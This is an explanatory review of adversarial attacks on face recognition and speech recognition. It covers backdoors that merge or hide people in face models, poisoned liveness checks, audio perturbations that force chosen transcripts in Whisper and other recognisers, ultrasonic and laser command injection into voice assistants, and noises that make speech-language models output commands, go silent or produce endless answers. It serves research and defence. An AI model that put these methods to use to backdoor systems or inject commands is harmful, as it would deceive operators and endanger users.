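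| Merges two people | SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.66% | 77.48% |

The two people don't have to look alike. The altered model matched photographs of the actor Morgan Freeman with photographs of the actor Scarlett Johansson 98.47% of the time. Hiding ten people in the same model reduced its accuracy on LFW only to 98.87%.

Merging succeeds less often on SLLFW because that harder collection requires a stricter threshold. Merging brings two people's photographs together but also spreads them out, so a strict threshold still separates some of them. A border system with an FMR of one in a million would also use a stricter threshold than the LFW test, so merging would probably work less well there. Hiding a person, by contrast, works better with a strict threshold.

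### Why an accuracy test cannot reveal it

An accuracy test compares a model's answers with the truth on a fixed collection of pairs. The original and altered models can therefore differ in measured accuracy by no more than the share of test pairs on which they give different answers:

|accuracy before − accuracy after| ≤ share of test pairs with different answers

If the chosen people aren't in the collection, the only signs of the backdoor are slight side effects on other people. The Freeman and Johansson backdoor lowered accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, about one pair in LFW's standard test of 6,000. Ordinary retraining could easily change accuracy by that much.

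A bigger test hardly helps. A million people form about 500 billion pairs, so a test of a million random pairs has a one in 500,000 chance of including a particular merged pair. Even if it did, the tester would see one extra false match and have no reason to suspect tampering. To detect it, the tester would need to know which people to check, which only the attacker knows.

Inspecting the model is more promising, though not decisive. Zehavi and colleagues describe a mathematical check of the network's final layer that detects their change, but they also present a variant of the change that evades the check. A buyer can verify that a file is identical to the one the original developer published, but this doesn't help if the seller openly says he has adapted the model.

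### Backdoors that respond to a pattern

Most research concerns backdoors that need a trigger, such as a particular pair of sunglasses. The attacker usually plants these backdoors through data poisoning, adding the trigger to some of the training pictures so that the network learns to respond to it.

An accuracy test can expose some of these backdoors. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found that methods designed for classifiers with a fixed list of people work poorly in face verification, where the system must compare people it never saw in training. Voth (2025) reports in the paper's supplement that models trained this way made so many errors on clean pictures that people would be unlikely to use them. Voth and colleagues devised a training method for face verification, but it requires control over both the data and how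 the model learns.

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, showed that poisoned data alone can be enough. They studied complete systems made up of a face detector, a liveness check and a face matcher, and tampered with one of the three networks at a time. In their scenario, an insider enrols while wearing a pattern, and anyone who later wears the same pattern matches the insider. The attack has to survive every stage:

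success = share of faces detected × share passed as live × share matched

A poisoned matcher tested alone accepted up to 100% of such pairs and remained about as accurate as before on clean pictures. But in a complete system, a separate liveness check stopped about 80% of faces with a small patch. In the system the paper reports in most detail, the best result for a poisoned matcher was 71.3%, with a faint pattern across the whole face. A poisoned liveness check did better, at 82.5%.

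The highest figure, 93.4%, came from a poisoned face detector, which misplaced the eyes and mouth so that the software aligned the face wrongly. This test shows only that the matcher failed. Le Roux and colleagues say that the misaligned faces also subvert the liveness check, but they ran the test on pictures of live people, whom a liveness check should accept.

Several conditions make the attack less alarming than these rates suggest. The researchers added the patterns to image files, so the figures don't measure how well a printed pattern would work when photographed. In the main experiments, they poisoned at least 5% of the training pictures, which a dishonest data supplier could do more easily than an outsider. The attacker also needs an insider who can enrol while wearing something odd. When Le Roux and colleagues tried to remove the need for an insider by training a matcher to match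 one pattern with many ordinary users, the success rate never exceeded 15.2%. With an insider, tampering may be unnecessary, because a specially computed mask worn at enrolment worked about as well against untampered models as the patch backdoors did.

Liveness checks have a similar weakness. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes hiding features of a chosen spoof in training pictures of live faces without visibly changing the pictures. A detector trained on them may then accept that spoof as live, while appearing to work normally on other spoofs.

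Defenders can try to identify the accessory that triggers a compromised face recognition network. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) present a method whose top five candidates included the correct accessory, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, 74% of the time, compared with 56% for simple trial and error.

Searching for a trigger can't find the backdoors of Zehavi and colleagues, which have none. An operator could instead run a second, independently developed model on the photographs of everyone on file and compare its matches with those of the deployed model. If the deployed model had been altered to merge two people, their photographs would match only in that model. If it had been altered to hide someone, that person's photographs would match each other only in the second model. This comparison would not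 detect an attacker who has not enrolled yet.

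## Altering audio so that a speech recogniser writes a chosen sentence

To make a speech recogniser write a particular sentence, an attacker has to turn that sentence into its most probable text. Suppose he has a recording x, a target text t and a copy of the recogniser. He looks for a change d to the sound samples that solves this problem:

minimise size(d) + c × L(x + d, t)

L is the loss, a number that falls as the recogniser gives the target text a higher probability. The constant c sets the weight given to fooling the recogniser relative to keeping the change small. The gradient shows whether to raise or lower each audio sample, as it does for the pixels of a face, and the attacker adjusts the samples in many small steps.

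### The loss for a whole sentence

In the two most common designs, the loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

L(x + d, t) = −log P(t | x + d)

The loss is zero if the recogniser assigns the target a probability of one, 0.69 if the probability is a half, and about 13.8 if it is one in a million. The two designs compute this probability differently.

Recognisers that label each slice of sound with a letter or a blank can reach the same text by several labellings, because they merge repeats and delete blanks. A method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) therefore adds up the probabilities of these labellings. Suppose a recording has three slices and the target is "hi". The network gives h, i and the blank probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in the first slice, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in the second, and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the third. Five labellings produce "hi":

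| Labelling | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| h, h, i | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.126 |
| h, i, i | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.168 |
| h, blank, i | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.126 |
| blank, h, i | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.063 |
| h, i, blank | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.048 |

The total is 0.531, which gives a loss of 0.63. The attacker doesn't have to decide when each letter should occur, because the gradient is weighted towards the labellings that are already most probable.

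For an encoder-decoder model such as Whisper, the loss is a sum with one term for each piece of text:

L = −log P(piece 1 | sound) − log P(piece 2 | piece 1, sound) − …

Each term of the loss assumes that the recogniser has written the earlier pieces of the target correctly. In a real transcription, a wrong first piece can cause errors in everything after it. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found the first piece especially hard to change on Whisper and gave it extra weight in the loss.

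Causing errors in a transcript is much easier than forcing a chosen sentence. Researchers measure errors with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "please call the office today" and the recogniser writes "please call off this today", two of the five words are wrong, so the rate is 40%. An empty transcript scores 100%, and a transcript with many invented words can score higher. A targeted attack usually counts as a success only if the transcript matches the target exactly. If altered audio had an independent 90% chance of producing each word of a ten-word target, the whole sentence would come out right only 35% of the time. An untargeted attack with the same chance of making each word wrong would reach a word error rate of 90%.

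### The first attacks on whole sentences

According to Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), the best earlier targeted attack on speech recognition could only replace a phrase with one that sounded similar. They removed this restriction for DeepSpeech, an open recogniser trained with CTC. They took 100 clips from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose ten random wrong sentences as targets for each. With full knowledge of the model, they made DeepSpeech transcribe the exact target sentence in all 1,000 cases.

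On average, the loudest point of the change was 31 decibels below the loudest point of the recording. Every 20 decibels is a factor of ten in amplitude, so this is about 2.8%. For 95% of the changes, the difference was between 15 and 45 decibels, or from 18% down to 0.6% of the recording's peak amplitude, so some must have been fairly easy to hear.

The size of the change also depended on what the attacker wanted:

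| Starting sound | Text forced | Average peak of the change | Share of the recording's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | A random sentence | −31 decibels | 2.8% |
| Classical music | A random sentence | −20 decibels | 10% |
| Speech | 50 letters per second, the model's maximum | −18 decibels | 13% |
| Speech | Nothing | below −45 decibels | less than 0.6% |

Carlini and Wagner think longer recordings were easier to alter partly because forcing silence is easy. With a long recording, the attacker can mute the sounds he doesn't need and keep those that nearly fit the target, but with a short one he has to create new sounds.

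They also reduced the average change from −31 to −38 decibels by no longer trying to make letters more probable once they were correct. However, these quieter examples worked reliably only if the recogniser took the most probable label for each slice. When it compared several candidate texts, as many recognisers do, its transcription was often close to the target but not exact.

The one-step gradient method, which worked well on known face models, could not make DeepSpeech write a chosen sentence. The recogniser's response to changes in the sound was too nonlinear for one large step to work. A little random noise was also enough to spoil the finished examples. Making them survive the noise required changes about three times as large, and making them survive MP3 compression required changes between five and six times as large.

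### Hiding the change under louder sounds

A change that is small in decibels can be easier to hear than a larger one because of auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression uses this effect to save space by discarding the parts of a recording that listeners would not hear. An attacker can instead hide changes to the audio in those parts.

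Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to limit how much they changed the audio at each moment and frequency. They attacked Kaldi, an open toolkit that combines a neural network with older statistical methods. Their partial analysis of an Amazon Echo's firmware suggested that the device also used Kaldi.

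The abstract gives a success rate of "up to 98%", which apparently comes from a lenient setting that let the change exceed the hearing threshold by up to 40 decibels. In a separate test with 1,000 optimisation steps, Kaldi got 5% of the target's words wrong in that setting and 77% wrong when the limit was 10 decibels. The attack could still succeed under stricter limits, as at most 9 of 100 attempts failed in any setting that the researchers ran for up to 5,000 steps. But each step can add noise, so a strict limit with many steps does not necessarily make the result quieter.

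Twenty-two listeners transcribed original and altered speech almost equally well, with word error rates of 12.59% and 12.61% respectively. None of them made out the hidden text that the recogniser would write. In a second test, listeners who could compare the two versions directly usually rated the original higher, so they could often hear that something had changed.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, built masking into the objective itself:

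minimise L(x + d, t) + α × average of max(0, level of d − masking threshold of x)

The average runs over frequencies. The second term is zero wherever the recording masks the change, so even a fairly loud change there adds nothing to it. Optimising both terms from the start worked badly, so Qin and colleagues first found a small change that fooled the recogniser, then adjusted it to fall below the masking threshold. With full knowledge of Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser from Google, they made it output full chosen sentences in 100% of cases. They report that the changes were effectively imperceptible in a listening study.

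### Whisper and the difference between noise and attack

OpenAI trained Whisper on about 680,000 hours of recordings, and it copes with background noise far better than earlier models. Olivier and Raj tested whether it also resists adversarial changes. They described the size of a change by its signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the overall strength of the speech with that of the added sound:

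signal-to-noise ratio in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(|x| / |d|)

Here |x| and |d| are the magnitudes of the two lists of samples, treated as vectors. A higher ratio means a quieter change. At 35 decibels, the added sound has about 1.8% of the speech's amplitude, and at 45 decibels about 0.6%. Carlini and Wagner compared only the loudest points, so their decibel figures can't be compared directly with these.

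The table shows results for five of the nine versions of Whisper that Olivier and Raj tested. The first three columns of figures are word error rates, and the last two describe the targeted attack:

| Version | No attack | White noise as strong as the speech | Untargeted attack at 40 decibels | Chosen sentence forced | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, English only | 3.4% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 16 of 17 | 41.3 decibels |
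| Medium, English only | 1.7% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 13 of 17 | 40.5 decibels |
| Small, multilingual | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 9 of 17 | 32.0 decibels |
| Medium, multilingual | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 11 of 17 | 29.5 decibels |
| Large, multilingual | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 14 of 17 | 26.6 decibels |

White noise as strong as the speech did about as much damage as an adversarial change with one ten-thousandth of the noise's energy. An operator who tested only with ordinary noise would therefore not discover the weakness. Whisper's huge training set did not protect it from the untargeted attack. At 40 decibels, the small multilingual Whisper had a word error rate of 61.5%, and a recogniser of similar size trained only on LibriSpeech, a much smaller collection of read audiobooks, had a rate of 63.2%.

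The targeted results are less certain because they come from only 17 recordings and one target sentence, a voice command to open a harmful website. The four smaller multilingual versions produced this sentence in 47 of 68 attempts, compared with 60 of 68 for the English-only versions of the same sizes. Training on many languages may therefore make a targeted attack somewhat harder.

According to the abstract, changes with a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 to 45 decibels are enough, but three of the multilingual versions needed louder changes, which have lower ratios. For the large version, the average ratio was 26.6 decibels, which puts the change at 4.7% of the speech's amplitude. Olivier and Raj also say that they counted only successes above 30 decibels, which is hard to reconcile with two averages below that limit.

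Computing the change for each recording takes time, up to about 25 minutes for a targeted attack on the medium version, so these attacks suit uploaded files better than live conversation. Olivier and Raj give the example of a platform that transcribes uploads to find hateful speech. Someone could alter a hateful recording so that the filter misses it, or a harmless one so that the filter blocks it.

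### One sound for every recording

A universal perturbation is a single change that works on many recordings, including ones the attacker has never heard. The attacker computes it once, by optimising the average result over a collection of examples, and can then add it to any recording without further computation. Because it is not adapted to the words in each recording, researchers have mostly used it for simpler goals than producing a chosen sentence.

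One attack makes Whisper mistake the language of a recording. Whisper's multilingual versions identify the language before transcribing. Olivier and Raj used 70 sentences in seven languages to compute one faint sound that pushed the medium version towards Serbian. At about 40 decibels, it raised the word error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points in every language tested. Changes computed separately for each recording caused more errors at 45 decibels, with word error rates above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in Whisper's training data.

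An attacker can also change the task Whisper performs without choosing the sentence it writes. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, describe Raina and Gales's *Controlling Whisper* (2024) as an attack that forces the model to translate speech instead of transcribing it.

Suppression attacks aim for an empty transcript. Whisper stops when it writes a special end marker, so an attacker can try to make that marker the first thing it writes. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, give the objective of *Muting Whisper* (2024), an earlier attack of this kind. For a short sound a placed in front of recordings x₁, x₂ and so on, it is

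maximise over a: the sum of log P(first piece = end marker | a followed by xᵢ)

This targeted attack has the easiest target, since the attacker has to control only one piece of text. Wong and Shen found that a sound at about a quarter of the amplitude recommended in the earlier work was still effective on small models. In their final test on 250 recordings, the tiny English version produced empty transcripts 93% of the time, and the small one 94%.

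Wong and Shen also tried partial suppression, in which the end marker may come a few pieces later, and claim that this makes the sound even less noticeable. Their evidence is weak. In one table, 99.5% of the small version's transcripts are empty, yet the average length is 123 pieces, about the same as without an attack, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. In another table, partial suppression emptied only 22.5% of that version's transcripts. They acknowledge that its training had not settled and that most of their results came from a single run.

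### Transcripts that are both wrong and very long

Keeping the end marker from appearing has the opposite effect and makes the transcript run on. An encoder-decoder recogniser does a round of computation for every piece it writes, so a longer transcript takes more time and money. *MORE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines this with an attack on accuracy. The method first makes the correct text improbable. It then lowers the probability of the end marker and rewards the model for doubling its own output, then doubling it again. Recognisers of this kind tend to fall into such loops anyway, because each repetition makes the next one more probable.

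Gao and colleagues tested five sizes of Whisper, with full knowledge of the models, on 500 recordings from each of two collections. These are the results for the large version on LibriSpeech at 35 decibels:

| Attack | Word error rate | Average length in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 22 |
| Ordinary multi-step gradient attack | 33.3% | 22 |
| SlothSpeech (2023), aimed at length alone | 34.2% | 80 |
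| MORE | 53.7% | 301 |

In one example, Whisper wrote "and her voice" more than a hundred times. Gao and colleagues cut each transcript to the length of the correct one before scoring it, so the extra length does not inflate the word error rates.

MORE doesn't force a chosen sentence. On the smaller versions of Whisper, it raised the word error rate about as much as the ordinary attack, so its main contribution there is producing longer transcripts. A transcription service could limit the damage by cutting off transcripts that are implausibly long for the recording. Gao and colleagues also suggest detecting repetition while the model is transcribing.

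### Whether an altered recording also fools other recognisers

In all the experiments described so far, the researchers had full access to the model they attacked. Attackers of commercial services usually lack that access, so they depend on transfer.

*The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2021) reviewed attacks on speech and speaker recognition, tested transfer experimentally, and concluded that such attacks "almost universally fail to transfer". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) also found only limited transfer between DeepSpeech and an encoder-decoder recogniser. According to Xie and colleagues, further work by Abdullah's group in 2022 found that optimised targeted attacks were unlikely to transfer between real-world recognisers.

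*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), another review, disputed this conclusion. It reported that targeted examples made on DeepSpeech also worked on Microsoft's Bing speech service, and attributed earlier failures to examples that contained only weak traces of the target phrase. If that is right, an attacker could improve transfer by making the target phrase more pronounced, though this would probably make the change more audible. But a few successful examples prove only that transfer is possible, which is compatible with Abdullah and colleagues' finding that it nearly always fails.

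Targeted transfer should be rare because a second recogniser has to produce every word of the chosen sentence. If a change made on one recogniser had an independent 50% chance of producing each intended word on another, a ten-word target would come out complete about once in 1,000 attempts, although about half the words in each transcript would be the attacker's. Transfer is easier in face verification, where an altered face only has to land somewhere in a wide region around the victim's embedding, and the multi-step gradient method transferred well there.

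Two attacks from 2026 transfer better, but both are untargeted. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, suspected that changes to individual sound samples depend too much on the details of one model. Their method converts speech into features that describe its sounds at a higher level, changes those features, and uses a vocoder, a network that generates sound from features, to turn them back into speech:

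altered recording = V(E(x) + d)

E is the network that computes the features, V is the vocoder, and d is now a change to the features. The optimisation lowers the probability that the small version of Whisper assigns to the correct transcript. The errors come from this attack rather than from the speech conversion. When Liao and colleagues left out the part of the objective that attacks the recogniser, the word error rate was only 6.6%, compared with 4.75% for the original recordings.

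Ten volunteers could not tell the altered recording from the original in 86% of pairs. They transcribed the altered speech with a word error rate of 5.47%, so the words remained clear to people.

*Hearing the Unspoken* describes an attack on live speech. An attacker cannot compute a change for words nobody has said yet, so Xie and colleagues had a language model predict the next words from the transcript so far. A second network then used the prediction and the sound already heard to generate three seconds of interference. The added sound was much stronger than in the Whisper experiments, at 10% of the speech's amplitude (a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels). White noise at that level had almost no effect.

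Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which appear in both studies, are recognisers that use CTC. The table gives the highest word error rates that Xie and colleagues report for each pair of models, and Liao and colleagues' results on models without added defences:

| Attack | Made on | Tested on | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper small | Whisper small | 75.4% |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper small | Whisper large | 53.0% |
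| Liao and colleagues | Whisper small | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 42.1% |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper small | HuBERT | 39.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | Wav2Vec 2.0 | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 35.6% |
| Xie and colleagues | Wav2Vec 2.0 | HuBERT | 19.1% |
| Xie and colleagues | HuBERT | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 12.0% |

The attack by Xie and colleagues did not transfer from CTC models to the small version of Whisper, whose word error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. They suggest that Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to correct damage to a short stretch of sound, which a CTC model does less well. The attack by Liao and colleagues did transfer in the opposite direction, from Whisper to CTC models. The two results are compatible, since an attack strong enough to mislead Whisper may also mislead models that rely less on context.

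The 35.6% word error rate that Xie and colleagues report also overstates what a live attack would achieve, because it assumes the interference starts with no delay. Their system took 0.6 seconds on average to generate the interference. The word error rate was 16% to 21% with a half-second delay and 11% to 19% with a one-second delay.

The role of the predictions is also uncertain. The attack did better with predicted words than with the recogniser's own transcript of the words to come. With no delay, it also beat a gradient attack that had the complete recording in advance. More information should not make an attack weaker, so the gradient attack was probably far from the best possible.

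Liao and colleagues provide stronger evidence that errors can transfer, but they did not test commercial services. Their attack could help someone keep a recording from being searchable or get it past a speech filter. It would not help someone make a voice assistant write a particular command, because the attacker cannot control which wrong words appear.

If a product runs an unmodified open model and the attacker knows which version, he can develop the attack on the same model, so it doesn't need to transfer to a different one. In Wong and Shen's test, a sound that made the small English version of Whisper return an empty transcript in 95% of cases never did so on the tiny version, and an attack developed on the tiny version also failed on the small one. Many companies instead adapt an open model to their own recordings, so the attacker has a model closely related to theirs. *TransferBreaker*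 (2026) is about ways to stop attacks from transferring to such adapted models.

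## Playing manipulated sound to a voice assistant

A voice assistant, such as Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa, waits for a wake word, transcribes what follows and carries out the command. An attacker usually can't give the assistant an audio file directly and has to play the sound near the device, so the sound has changed by the time it reaches the recogniser.

The loudspeaker adds noise and reproduces some frequencies too weakly. The room adds echoes and background noise. The microphone distorts the sound again, and the device may compress the recording before sending it to a server. Even a little random noise stopped Carlini and Wagner's altered files from working.

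### How a room changes a sound

A microphone picks up the direct sound first, then weaker copies that have bounced off walls and furniture. The room impulse response h lists the strength of the sound arriving at each delay. The recording is the convolution of the original sound x with this list, written x ∗ h:

recorded(n) = h(0) x(n) + h(1) x(n − 1) + h(2) x(n − 2) + …

Suppose an attacker changes three successive samples by 2, 0 and −1, and the room produces one echo, at half the amplitude, two samples later. The changes that reach the microphone are 2, 0, 0, 0 and −0.5. The echo of the first change cancels the third, and the echo of the third changes a sample that the attacker left alone.

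A real response has thousands of values. Sound travels only about 2 centimetres between samples at 16,000 samples a second, so moving the loudspeaker slightly changes the response. Since the attacker can hardly know it in advance, he can optimise for many simulated rooms at once, much as a maker of adversarial glasses averages over angles and lighting:

maximise over x: E[ P(t | x ∗ h) ], with h drawn at random from H

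Here t is the target sentence and H is a range of rooms and positions. Each room and position strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. A change that relies on a few frequencies will fail in some rooms, so averaging over H favours changes that spread the evidence for the target across more frequencies.

Qin and colleagues used simulated rooms in this way, but their attack worked only in simulation. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, played their examples through a loudspeaker. They had full knowledge of the open recogniser Kaldi and drew a new simulated room after every ten optimisation steps. They computed 20 examples per setting, discarded any too distorted to play, and played the rest five times each in a laboratory with adjustable echo. The table shows how many produced the exact target sentence, with the word error rate against the target in brackets:

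| Time for the echo to fade by 60 decibels | Simulated echo of 512 samples | Simulated echo of 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 seconds | 5 of 20 (42.2%) | 2 of 20 (33.3%) |
| 0.51 seconds | 1 of 20 (68.9%) | 2 of 20 (42.0%) |
| 0.65 seconds | 0 of 20 (91.6%) | 2 of 20 (68.7%) |

Simulating a longer echo helped most in the room with the most echo, but it required a louder change. The average signal-to-noise ratio fell from 7.6 to 3.2 decibels, meaning the added sound rose from about 42% to 69% of the speech's amplitude. When the researchers also tried to hide the change below the threshold of hearing, only 2 of 20 examples worked with the longer echo and none with the shorter one.

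In tests by Schönherr and colleagues, examples tailored to the laboratory did no better than examples made for rooms in general. The paper reports that the general examples "clearly" outperformed the tailored ones, which is true of the word error rates, but each approach produced six complete successes across speech, music and birdsong. One example worked even with the loudspeaker outside an office with its door open. An attacker can compute many files and keep the best, so a low success rate per file does not rule out an attack.

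### Music that carries a command

The altered recordings in *Imperio* exploit the recogniser's errors so that the model transcribes something different from what people hear. *CommanderSong* (2018) did the same with songs, but added random noise during optimisation instead of simulating rooms. The researchers played the songs 1.5 metres from an iPhone 6S, then passed the phone's recordings to Kaldi. The iPhone served only as a microphone, so this was not an attack on Siri.

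The reported success rates of 60% to 96% are percentages of words recognized correctly, not of complete commands. One command had 12 words. If errors were independent, all 12 would be recognized correctly 61% of the time at the 96% rate, and about once in 460 attempts at the 60% rate. The added sound had more than 80% of the song's amplitude. About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal, though none identified a word of the command.

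In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) attacked commercial assistants, including Google Home, Amazon Echo, Siri and Microsoft's Cortana, without access to their models. They found at least one working audio file for 98% of the commands they tried. This figure measures how often their search eventually succeeded, not how often a given file worked. They also warn that listeners who know the hidden command find it easier to hear, so a fair listening test needs people who have not been told what it is.

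*PhantomSound* (2023) reports attacks with sound played through the air on five popular commercial devices. A targeted attack needed about 1,500 queries, or 25 minutes. The attack also had a success rate above 95% against three liveness checks, which try to distinguish a live person from a loudspeaker.

### Noise that only the recogniser understands

An attacker can also start with a spoken command and distort it until people no longer recognise it as speech. *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016) did this by working backwards from the acoustic features, according to Schönherr and colleagues. These features leave out much of the sound, so very different waveforms can produce nearly the same features. The attacker can therefore distort the sounds people need to understand the command while preserving the features the recogniser uses.

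The recogniser's transcription is correct in the sense that the sound was built from that command. But the attack is audible, and someone in the room may become suspicious even without understanding the noise. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) targeted the step that calculates features from the audio. Most recognisers do this similarly, so the attacker did not need to know the particular model.

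### Commands made inside the microphone

Ultrasonic attacks use ordinary speech and need no error by the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, exploited a defect in microphones, whose output is not exactly proportional to the incoming sound s:

output = A s + B s²

The attacker transmits an ultrasonic tone whose strength follows the speech signal m, so that s = (1 + m) cos(ωt), where ω sets the frequency of the tone. Because cos²(ωt) equals ½ + ½ cos(2ωt), the squared term becomes

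B s² = (B/2)(1 + 2m + m²) + ultrasound

The B × m term is the original speech, now at audible frequencies, and m² adds some distortion. The device's filter removes the remaining ultrasound, but only after the microphone has created the speech, which nobody nearby hears.

The researchers tested 16 kinds of device with laboratory equipment. Only an iPhone 4s, an Amazon Echo and an Apple Watch accepted commands from more than a metre away:

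| Device | Greatest distance for a command | Greatest distance for the wake word |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| iPhone 6s | 4 cm | 12 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | failed | 2 cm |

A portable transmitter worked from up to 27 centimetres away. At about 20 centimetres, an attacker could expect good results in an office, but simulated street noise cut the Apple Watch's recognition of "turn on airplane mode" from 100% to 30%. *Inaudible Voice Commands*, another 2017 study, reported success rates of 100% on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% on an Echo at 2 metres.

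*Light Commands* (2020) replaced ultrasound with a laser whose brightness followed the speech signal. The microphone converted the light into an electrical signal as if it were sound. The researchers injected commands into products using Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Facebook's Portal, from more than 100 metres away and through closed windows. Echo and noise in the room don't affect the light, but the beam has to reach the microphone.

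Training a recogniser to resist adversarial examples would not stop either attack, because the recogniser receives real speech and transcribes it correctly. Defences need to change the hardware or check the signal. Zhang and colleagues proposed microphones that suppress ultrasound and reported that the iPhone 6 Plus resisted the attack well, but the later iPhone 6s and 7 Plus accepted commands. The team's software detector classified all 14 test recordings correctly, but every recording was of a synthetic voice saying "Hey Siri".

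Researchers proposed another detector, EarArray, in 2021. It relies on ultrasound fading faster with distance than audible sound does, according to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), which still calls DolphinAttack hard to stop. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) notes that the attacker needs special ultrasonic transmitters. The distances measured in 2017 and 2020 depend on particular microphones and cannot be applied to current products. New tests on current devices are needed to show whether manufacturers have since blocked these attacks, because the results on music do not show this.

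### Assistants that take instructions directly from sound

Newer assistants can use a speech-language model, which connects a speech encoder to a large language model. Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, combines Whisper's large encoder with a language model of about seven billion parameters. It can transcribe speech, and it can also translate speech or answer a spoken question without first writing a transcript. An attacker can therefore try to change the task the model performs or the answer it gives, as well as the words it recognizes.

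Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, computed short noises that made Qwen2-Audio output a chosen sentence, such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". With full knowledge of the model, they succeeded in 100% of attempts with audio files. They then played a noise from a Chromebook laptop, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model:

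| Variations simulated during optimisation | Success through the air |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Shifts in time | 0% |
| Shifts in time and random noise | 0% |
| Shifts in time and missing frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

The benefit of removing random frequency bands is consistent with the account of room echo above, because a noise that still works without those bands cannot depend on a few frequencies. The percentages come from ten runs of the model with different random choices, not from ten rooms or phones, and the paper does not give a distance. Changing the sampling rate by 20% after recording, or compressing the recording with the neural compression program EnCodec, reduced success to zero. The attacker had not prepared for either change, and Sadasivan and colleagues expect he could adapt.

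The model also only transcribed the dangerous sentences and could not delete a calendar or use a bank account. For any harm to occur, an assistant would have to treat the transcribed words as an instruction. The researchers acknowledge that they did not model wake-word detection or payment passwords.

### Silencing some speakers and not others

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, extended the earlier attacks that made Whisper return an empty transcript. They added the same 3.2-second sound to the start of every recording. Qwen2-Audio then returned no text for at least 99.9% of the test recordings. Granite-Speech, an IBM model, returned no text for 98.5% when it chose the most probable piece of text at each step, but for 46.0% when it compared several candidate texts.

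They then trained sounds to silence only one group of speakers. These are five of the six settings they tested, all on Qwen2-Audio:

| Intended effect | Silenced in the target group | Silenced in the other group | Word error rate in the other group, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence women, keep men | 92.2% | 14.7% | 5.9%, 19.4% |
| Silence men, keep women | 71.2% | 0.3% | 4.5%, 6.6% |
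| Silence English, keep French | 85.4% | 0% | 10.3%, 12.6% |
| Silence French, keep English | 62.1% | 2.6% | 5.6%, 19.0% |
| Silence Chinese, keep English | 92.6% | 0% | 5.6%, 14.9% |

The attack is selective, but Ma and colleagues overstate this when they say it leaves other groups unaffected. Transcription errors for men more than tripled when the sound was meant to silence women. A company that checked only its overall accuracy might still miss how unevenly the attack affects different speakers.

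Another sound overrode the written instruction to translate speech into French, and the model produced an English transcript instead. The researchers needed full knowledge of the model to compute these sounds, though a finished sound also worked with instructions not used in training. They tested the sounds only in audio files, without playing them through the air. This is realistic for someone who uploads a recording to avoid moderation, but not for someone trying to silence a speaker across a room.

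### Answers that do not stop

A denial-of-service attack tries to use up a system's computing capacity. Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Never Stop Speaking*, did this to three open speech-language models by making the end marker less probable, as MORE did with Whisper. They had full knowledge of each model and altered 100 recordings from each of two collections. An attack counted as successful if the answer reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, the pieces in which the models generate text and sound:

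| Model | Attack success rate | Average length normally | Average length under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-Audio | 87% | 198 tokens | 942 tokens |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 84% | 214 tokens | 920 tokens |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83% | 187 tokens | 913 tokens |

Much of the extra output was silence, and the words of the answer stayed largely the same. Memory use also rose, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. For Fun-Audio-Chat, it gives normal use as 20.26 gigabytes in a table and 17.26 in the text, so the increase to 21.93 is either 8% or 27%.

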